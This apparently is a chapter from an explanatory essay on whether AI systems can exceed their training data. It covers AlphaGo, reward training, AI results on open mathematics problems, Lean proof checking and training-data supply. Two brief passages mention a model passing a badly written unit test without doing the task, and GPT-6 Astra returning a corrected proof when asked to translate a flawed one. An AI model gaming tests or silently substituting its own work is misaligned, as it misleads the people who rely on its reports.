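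A program that only imitated people would therefore have had a 63% chance of playing that move at least once in 10,000 attempts. The move was arguably within that program's range by the standard Yue and colleagues apply to language models. But the program would have had no basis for preferring it. AlphaGo chose it after searching through possible continuations and estimating who would win. So a system can make a real discovery by making a very unlikely option likely, if it has a way to detect that the option is good.

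A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero extended the same approach to chess and shogi. Its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. Before each move, a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network makes the search better in turn, so the program needs no stronger model to learn from.

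Self-play also avoids groups of attempts that all fail. A program that plays against itself has an opponent of equal strength, so even a weak program wins about half its decisive games and has a winner to learn from in each. The difficulty of a mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability, so developers have to provide suitable problems or have another program generate them.

Language also offers far more choices than Go. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, while a model with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens has that many options for every token. A model that began with random weights would practically never write a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reinforce. Pre-training solves this problem, as Patel argued in his interview with Sutton, but Yue and colleagues point out that it creates another, because almost every answer the model then tries is of a kind it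 learned from text.

The rules of Go also determine who has won, however strange the winning moves look to people. The closest equivalents for language models are proof checkers and unit tests, although a model can sometimes pass a badly written test without doing the task. Developers usually have to rely on people or other models to judge an essay or a business plan, so the limit that Silver and Sutton describe applies again.

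### Small models and frontier training

The largest models Yue and colleagues tested have 32 billion weights, and the other comparisons of pass@k described here used models with about 8 billion or fewer, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Leading developers probably also use more varied tasks and far more training, and their models can run code or search for information between steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with RLVR on a larger scale would eventually overtake its base model, and suggest letting a model act and respond to the results over many steps might help.

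Some of these findings should apply to models of any size. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight failures, whether the model has 8 billion weights or 2.8 trillion. But a larger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, so it can learn from rewards on more problems from the start. Each round of training can then bring further problems within reach, as long as the model doesn't lose too many rare solutions.

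High scores by frontier models don't show whether reward training added an ability unless they are compared with the base model's scores. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games, but OpenAI has not published how well its base model would do at the same games if given thousands of attempts. Researchers would need the weights from before and after reward training, and problems that neither version could have read about. If the base model failed a problem in 10,000 attempts and the reward-trained version solved it reliably, without worked solutions from another model, reward training would have added an ability that the base model lacked in practice.

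## What AI results on unsolved problems show

Unsolved problems offer another way to find out whether an AI system can go beyond its sources, because no text contains a solution that nobody has found. A system that solves one has exceeded its data in the strongest of the three senses. But developers have announced such solutions too early before, so a claim should meet four conditions:

1. The result is correct.
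2. Nobody had already published it or given it to the system.
3. Outsiders can tell how much of the work people did.
4. The developers report how many attempts failed.

A single new, correct proof refutes the claim that a system can never go beyond its sources, even if many attempts failed first. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because a random string of symbols is almost never a valid proof. The number of failures matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the system for the next problem.

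### AlphaEvolve's faster multiplication

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Zahavy discusses, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, then scores the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe its best-known result, a method for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

Each of the 16 numbers in the product of two 4×4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are matrices, so multiplying two 4×4 matrices as 2×2 grids of 2×2 blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

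The reduction in multiplications grows with the size of the matrices, because a program can apply the method to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

Anyone can check the method by writing out its 48 products and doing the algebra. Its novelty is harder to judge, because Abraham Waksman published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970. However, his method relies on a × b equalling b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it doesn't work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, and no earlier method that does so is known to have used as few multiplications for complex numbers.

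The researchers also reported that, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. They chose the problems and wrote the tests that scored its attempts, so the result shows what a language model can achieve as part of a search with a reliable score, not what it can achieve by imitation alone.

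### Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, some so obscure that a solution can go unnoticed for decades. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed, which was useful but not a mathematical discovery.

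Mathematicians also mistake solved problems for open ones. Boris Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* (2025) describes how Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, solved Problem 987 without knowing that Erdős had already done so. Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved the conjecture in Problem 707, for which Erdős had offered $1,000, and had ChatGPT write a version of their proof that a computer could check. But Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, before Erdős posed the problem.

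A better example came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 728. Mathematicians searched for an earlier solution and found none. Tao judged that the AI systems had worked more or less autonomously. However, the original wording of the problem was faulty, and people had only recently settled on what Erdős probably meant. Few mathematicians are likely to have tried to solve it, so the result is weak evidence of how the systems compare with people.

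### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. For example, every odd number has the form 2k + 1. To prove that its square is also odd, the author of the proof has to show that the square is twice some whole number, plus 1. The number 2k² + 2k works, because

(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

If the author gave 2k² + k instead, Lean would reject the proof. One part of Lean translates the proof into very small steps, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without understanding its business.

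In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that a certain function of complex numbers equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at some numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a well-known estimate, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains.

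Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long, so people cannot check it by reading it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. A day after the release, a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gave answers to all four:

- **Is the formal statement correct?** The proof uses the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.
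- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools found that it does.
- **Could the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?** Several other checkers, which programmers wrote in different languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they can never accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

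Lean does sometimes have flaws. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to and including 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's proof, according to the log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The results from the other checkers are therefore especially important, and they leave very little doubt about the proof.

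The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute awards the prize only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

Lean cannot determine whether a theorem is new or important, or who thought of the proof. It also cannot show that a proof in ordinary language is correct, even if an AI system claims to have translated that proof into Lean. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra was supposed to translate this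 proof into Lean, but it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The same problem affects the most famous result that OpenAI has announced. In September 2026 the company reported that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the problems for which the Clay Institute offers $1 million. The equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

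∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the fluid's viscosity, or resistance to flowing, and f is any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can. In the company's solution, a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest produces a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit, while its energy stays finite.

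It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would usually become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow for which the equation's other terms grow without limit but cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth.

The official problem has four versions. Two ask for a proof that a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly. The other two ask for an example in which smooth flow breaks down, and they allow an outside force. OpenAI's agents solved the versions that allow a force, so their result doesn't show what happens without one. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid with no outside force can also reach infinite speed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, their proof depends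 on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

#### Whether the proof is correct

OpenAI published its solution as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. The code compiled, and mathematicians generally believe the theorem is correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But Bastounis and colleagues found that the code does not follow the paper. In one step, the paper bounds a function using up to four more derivatives of the input than of the result, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes the Lean result weaker. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it are different.

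Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the code solves the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs. It is therefore reasonable to accept the theorem and leave mathematicians to check the written proof.

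#### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff guided the agents' work on the Navier–Stokes problem. They gave different versions of it to separate groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had received such help. OpenAI has not reported that its staff supplied any mathematical ideas of their own, but they chose which of the agents' ideas to pursue.

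OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. The rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. They had used AI tools in their research, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster told NPR that he suspects OpenAI knew far more about their approach than it admits. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, and points out that its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force. But it says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

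Outsiders therefore can't be sure how independent the discovery was. Even if OpenAI is right, the rumours gave it a reason to use a lot of computing power on the problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at a time, and the first solution came after 88 hours. NPR estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI's agents had also worked on the other unsolved Clay problems and a few more, and over half of the 300 billion tokens they produced went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

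### Hundreds of results at once

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. These better show how often a model succeeds, because OpenAI also reported trying about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. On average, each result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of reasoning.

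*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts the results OpenAI released. The company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of all the problems it tried, including a claimed full solution for about 6%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many possibilities. Most of the others were general proofs.

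About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the withdrawals followed the discovery of a sign error in one proof. A few corrections are normal in research mathematics, but specialists will need much longer than four days to look for subtle errors in hundreds of papers, or for earlier solutions like those that embarrassed OpenAI in 2025.

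The human contribution is also hard to judge, because a single prompt can contain anything from a bare question to a detailed plan, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose their prompts. The release is strong evidence that the model can solve new problems, since that claim would fail completely only if all of the about 156 results with Lean proofs were old, misstated or dependent on human help. It is weaker evidence that the model solved 372 of them.

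OpenAI's more recent claim concerns the Yang–Mills problem, also on the Clay Institute's list. The company says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental particles, has a sound mathematical basis. The claim can't yet count as evidence because the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

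### Known techniques and new ideas

A sceptic could accept that these proofs are new and still argue that AI systems only combine techniques that people invented. An earlier result about the Riemann zeta function fits this description. Claude found a weaker result about the function's zeros while trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic presented it as evidence that AI models can extend mathematicians' ideas in surprising ways.

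The later proof of the hypothesis itself is harder to classify. Alpöge chose the general approach and directed Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a chain of transformations. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

Mathematicians disagree about what Alpöge has achieved. James Maynard of Oxford had hoped a proof would explain the hypothesis, which almost nobody doubted. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge by comparing mathematics to a library that contains every possible book. In his view, Alpöge had found the right book and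 did not claim to have written it in the usual sense.

The comparison makes finding the book sound easier than it is. Nobody could find a 17-million-line proof by looking through all possible texts, so Alpöge and Claude must have had some way of recognising promising ideas. But that doesn't show any of their ideas were new. Alpöge himself thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and that most of his argument will turn out to be unnecessary. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of the proof's "new ideas". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has begun to write one, but until mathematicians understand the proof, they can't say whether it contains a new technique.

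Whether Claude contributed a new technique matters more for weaker versions of the claim that models can't exceed their data than for the claim itself. Mathematicians had access to every known technique and still had not proved the hypothesis in 167 years, so if Claude and Alpöge proved it with known techniques, the combination was still new. That would be consistent with the view that models can apply methods in new ways but get the methods from people. If the proof contains a technique that came from Claude, that view is wrong too.

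### Fields without a proof checker

Alpöge and Claude could check whether their proof worked without waiting for anyone to understand it. Sutton considers this kind of evaluation necessary for discovery. Collins had already accepted that computers might discover things in mathematics that people cannot. In most sciences, though, testing an idea takes an experiment, and people have to judge whether the experiment was worth doing.

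Hindustan Times points out that in medicine or materials science, software can't certify an answer that nobody can explain. If a model answered every question with the 9% success rate of OpenAI's mathematics model, a mathematician could use Lean to discard the wrong answers. A hospital would have to test about 11 treatments to find one that worked, and some of the others might harm patients. A model that could detect its own mistakes would be much more useful, because it could offer only well-supported treatments.

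More than half of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts had no complete Lean proof when the company released them. If mathematicians find few errors in those results, the model can probably judge a mathematical argument well without a proof checker. But a reader can judge a mathematical proof from the argument alone, while a new drug can fail even if the reasoning behind it is faultless, because the body may react in a way that nobody has yet measured.

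## What scraped internet text supplies and where it falls short

Training text can't include measurements that nobody has taken, and it also lacks much of what people do know. Some of that knowledge never reached the web, developers discard most of what did, and site owners have begun to block access to part of the rest. These gaps matter most for a base model, which has only its training text. A product that can search the web or run programs can fill some of them as it works.

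### From crawl to training set

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a free and growing archive of more than 250 billion web pages maintained by a non-profit. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the Allen Institute for AI on a family of models, gives one of the most thorough accounts of how Common Crawl pages are turned into a finished training set. The institute also released the models' training data.

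The institute began with 104 snapshots of the web, the last from December 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Software first extracted the readable text from each page's code. The amount of text extracted depends heavily on the software. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), taking all the text on every page gave about 100 billion tokens per crawl, while a tool that tries to keep only the main text gave 45 billion. The text it left out was presumably mostly menus, adverts and notices.

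The institute then used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols, and everything not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the original number. Of these, 67% were exact copies, partly because the crawler visits the same pages repeatedly. Of the remainder, 23% were near-copies, such as articles that differed only in their headers or footers. After deleting these copies and long passages repeated across pages, the institute had 9.7 billion documents. Other teams find similar amounts of duplication. In *CuraWeb* (2026), which covers 2013 to 2024, removing exact copies reduced the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

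Next, a program scored each page for quality. It had learned to recognize good text from examples, which included chatbot conversations from several collections and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Its examples of bad text were ordinary web pages. A page could therefore score well by resembling a clear explanation or a chatbot's reply, even if it was false.

The institute decided how much of each source to use by training many tiny models on different mixtures and using their test results to predict the best mixture. It also limited each source to roughly four to seven repetitions.

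| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the final mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

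The models therefore trained on the average mathematical page between four and five times, while at least two-thirds of the 9.7 billion web documents went unused. The web's share looks larger in the table because the institute repeated some of the pages with the best quality scores. The mix has no separate collection of published books, though some other developers include one. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SK Telecom, lists books alongside web text, code and synthetic data.

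"Trained on the internet" is a fair description of Olmo 3's pre-training, but it fits some newer models less well. In the data released with *K2-Horizon*, web and question-answering text takes up 5.3 of 21.6 terabytes. Most of the rest is worked solutions, reasoning about code, planning exercises and rewritten text. These file sizes don't show how often the team trained on each part.

Developers also train on shared data. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens behind *Motif 3* (2026), another Korean model, came from the Nemotron collections, which the chip maker Nvidia publishes. Shared sources like these may help explain why different companies' models give such similar answers to open-ended requests.

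### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would start training models on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

The number is easy to misread, because it doesn't mean 300 trillion different tokens. Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens, and their median estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion. They expected between 10% and 40% of web text to be good enough to use once duplicates were gone, and they assumed that training on it several times would be worth as much as having three to five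 times more of it. If developers keep 20% and repetition multiplies its value by four, 510 trillion becomes

510 × 0.2 × 4 = 408 trillion

This is in the same range as the headline figure, but it corresponds to only about 100 trillion different tokens.

The same researchers had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date back mainly because other teams had found ways to get more use out of existing text. Carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and papers, and repeating text worked better than the researchers had assumed.

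The sizes of published training sets allow a partial check on the later forecast. In 2024 the largest sets had around 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated past growth at 2.4 times a year, which would give 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI, the research group where most of them worked, also published a faster rate of 3.7 times a year, which would give 37 trillion and 137 trillion for the same years. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), so growth kept pace with the projections at first. But DeepSeek's V4 models of 2026 used 32 trillion and 33 trillion, well below either projection for that year.

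By this measure nobody has used up the stock, since 33 trillion is about a ninth of 300 trillion. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the size of their training sets, so the largest sets of 2026 may be much bigger. A single developer can also run short of text long before the total stock is used up. After filtering, the Allen Institute had about 8 trillion tokens of English web text from a decade of crawls. To get more, a developer has to add other languages, run its own crawler, buy text or generate it.

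Progress would continue for a while after the text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep making models larger while training them on a fixed 300 trillion tokens, and gain about as much as they would from 100 times more computing power, before the benefit levelled off.

### Using the same text again

The amount of text on the web grows by only about 3% a year, while the computing power that developers use for pre-training grows about fourfold. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, therefore asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power.

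Training larger models on the same text many times helped at first. Then the models began to overfit, learning peculiarities of those pages that don't occur elsewhere, and their loss on new text rose. A model with 1.4 billion weights ended up worse than one with 600 million. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier proposed a formula for the value of repeated text in which extra repetition never does harm, but they had left out most of the training runs in which it did.

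Kim and colleagues reduced the problem with weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, so that only patterns the text keeps supporting survive. The best value for their larger models was over 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. A model with 300 million weights would have a loss of about 3.60, and one with 1.4 billion about 3.47. No model trained this way could get below 3.43, however large.

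This apparent data limit depended on the training method. Kim and colleagues next trained several models separately on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged their scores for each token. Together, three models with 300 million weights each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size, perhaps because each had learned different patterns. The researchers estimate that the usual method would need about five times as much text to match their best combination of techniques. They also distilled eight models into one small model and kept 83% of the benefit.

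Two hundred million tokens is about 1/165,000 of what DeepSeek used. The improvements also held in the researchers' tests with more text, but they could only extrapolate to anything close to the size of a commercial training set. A follow-up, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), also reports that adding models kept lowering the loss as computing power increased. These techniques get more out of a text, which makes forecasts that text will run out less alarming, but they can't recover a fact that the text doesn't contain.

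### Rare subjects

A total in trillions says nothing about how much text there is on any one subject. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues studied this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), using models that learn from pictures with captions. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts, such as types of bird or aircraft, appeared in training sets of up to 400 million pictures, and compared the counts with how well 34 models handled each concept. Performance rose by equal amounts each time the number of examples was multiplied by the same factor:

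score = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose a is 20 and b is 10. A bird with 100 pictures then gets a score of 40, one with 1,000 gets 50, and one with 10,000 gets 60. If developers double the whole collection, every bird gains 3 points, whether common or rare. Raising a rare bird's score from 40 to 60 this way would take a collection 100 times larger. Sending someone to take 9,900 more pictures of that bird would be far cheaper. The law is therefore a reason to collect data on rare subjects deliberately rather than rely on bigger crawls.

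Language models show a similar pattern with facts. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had roughly ten relevant documents in its training text, and over 55% of those that had roughly 10,000. Its accuracy rose about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

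A fact can also be in the text without ending up in the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for two base models that trained on nearly the same amount of text, one with 284 billion weights and the other with 1.6 trillion:

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (factual questions from memory) | 33.9 | 62.6 |
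| TriviaQA (trivia) | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 86.9 | 87.5 |

The larger model got far more of the hard facts right but was hardly better at ordinary trivia or reasoning. At least some of the facts the smaller model missed were therefore probably in its training text. Storing facts completely takes a lot of repetition. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), researchers trained small models on the equivalent of about 650 passes through a data set of 60 million tokens so that they would memorize all of it.

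Rarity in the training data hurts a model less when a rule connects rare cases to common ones, as in shift ciphers. No rule connects one minor poet's birthplace to another's, so a model has to have seen facts like these or be able to look them up.

### Restrictions on scraping

A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text, and similar data sets. In less than a year, owners used robots.txt to restrict sites that supplied about 5% of the tokens. Among the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, the share was 28%. Terms of service placed some restriction on nearly 45% of the tokens, but ordinary crawlers don't interpret these legal documents.

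A 5% loss reduces the amount of text only slightly, but it has a larger effect on the kind of text that remains, because news sites and forums are among the most likely to object. A developer who respects their wishes gets an older, narrower collection, with less of the recent material that models most need.

Robots.txt is only a request, and several AI developers have been accused of ignoring it. The request can also come too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a set of captioned pictures whose web addresses came from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt. Even so, about 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files mentioned Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers attribute this to many owners objecting after Common Crawl had already archived their pages. New restrictions therefore limit future text much more than old text. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic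 for a large share of websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers. Crawlers can't ignore this block as easily as they can ignore robots.txt.

Copyright rulings have so far changed how developers get text more than how much they can use. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought and scanned, but not keep a library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 titles. In the same week as the Anthropic ruling, another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, but warned that training without permission could often be illegal if it damaged the market for the originals. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorized song lyrics. These are lower-court rulings on particular cases, and they don't settle the law.

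Together they favour developers with money. A company that can buy and scan millions of books has a source that smaller rivals lack, and publishers and forums now sell access to their text too. OpenAI signed agreements with News Corp and Reddit in 2024. A developer with neither money nor permission can still use public-domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) brings together eight terabytes of it, and models with 7 billion weights trained on this collection did about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, from 2023. Nobody has shown that it would be enough for a leading model now.

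### Training on generated text

If people don't write enough text for training, models can generate more. The best-known warning against this is a 2024 article in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had written, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture went on to list jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degeneration "model collapse".

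Model collapse removes rare things first. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand words. The chance that the rare word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model, trained on that text, can't learn the word, and neither can any model after that. Common words also drift in frequency, but they can drift back. Collapse therefore worsens the problem of rare subjects in particular.

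In that experiment, each generation's text mostly or entirely replaced what came before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original text and all the generated text instead, and report in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the models then no longer collapsed. They could prove why for a simple statistical model. Suppose every generation introduces an error of size e. If new data replace the old, the errors add up, and after ten generations the total is 10e. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the collection, so it shifts the result by a tenth as much and contributes a hundredth as much squared error. The total is

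e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 1.55e

and it stays below 1.65e however many generations follow.

Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so pages from before ChatGPT are still available, and developers don't have to train only on last year's output. They also remove some machine-written text. DeepSeek, for example, filters out pages that software has mass-produced from templates, citing the risk of model collapse.

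*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on the real data alone, because synthetic text makes up a growing share of the collection. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the damage to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and describes adding fresh real data in each generation as one remedy. Neither finding explains how generated text could make a model better than its sources.

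Generated text can make existing information easier to learn, for instance by stating a fact in several different forms, which is how rewording helped the small models of Abreu and colleagues to combine facts. It can also give a model information that is new to it. SK Telecom made some of its synthetic data with open models stronger than its own, so its model could learn things that its web text had not taught it. In both cases, the generated text contains only information about the world that people or the stronger model had already supplied.

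Checking a model's answers can add information that the model lacks. Suppose a model writes eight different answers to a question, exactly one of which is right, and gives each a probability of 1/8. Training on all eight would not teach it which one is right. A test that picks out the right answer supplies the missing log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A laboratory experiment supplies new facts about the world. A program that checks a proof or runs some code supplies an answer that already followed from the rules, though possibly one that nobody had worked out.

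The check doesn't have to be perfect. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues studied two tasks, a matrix calculation and news summarization. Training on generated answers made models worse at both, but using an imperfect verifier to select the answers prevented the decline. However, a check can only add information about what it measures. A model can learn from unit tests which programs run correctly, but not whether anyone finds them useful. That is why synthetic data has helped most in mathematics and programming, and why it does less to make up for shortages of text about medicine, local history or rare birds.

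### What people seldom write down

Even a complete copy of the web would give a distorted picture of life, because people write about what they think is worth mentioning. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed in 2013 that web text refers to people murdering more often than to people breathing. Scientists publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, and a finished contract doesn't show the drafts a lawyer rejected. A model trained on finished work therefore gets little information about how people did it.

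Some of this knowledge is written down but private. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would train on instant messages at scale, because of the legal problems and because competing companies hold the messages. Other knowledge exists only in people's heads, and developers now pay people to supply it. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write instructions and build the kinds of financial models junior bankers produce. Specialist companies recruit doctors, lawyers and engineers for similar work.

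Experts can also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging an answer. A lawyer's rubric for reviewing contracts might give credit for noticing a missing termination clause. DeepSeek uses rubrics for tasks that no program can check. It trains the model both to write answers and to judge them against the rubrics, and says this takes only a small number of human judgements. One expert's afternoon of work can therefore influence many thousands of practice attempts. The model still learns what experts approve of, so this method has the ceiling Silver and Sutton describe.

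A rubric also contains only what the expert can put into words. Records of people at work capture more. A coding assistant's log shows which files it opened, which commands failed and what it tried next, and SK Telecom greatly increased the share of such records in its training data. Video is the closest equivalent for physical skills. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice their estimate for text on the indexed web, although much of the video shows nothing a model would need. In Collins's laser example, a video would have shown how to mount the capacitor, and a model could have copied the arrangement without knowing why it mattered.

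## How far designers can foresee and restrict a model's abilities

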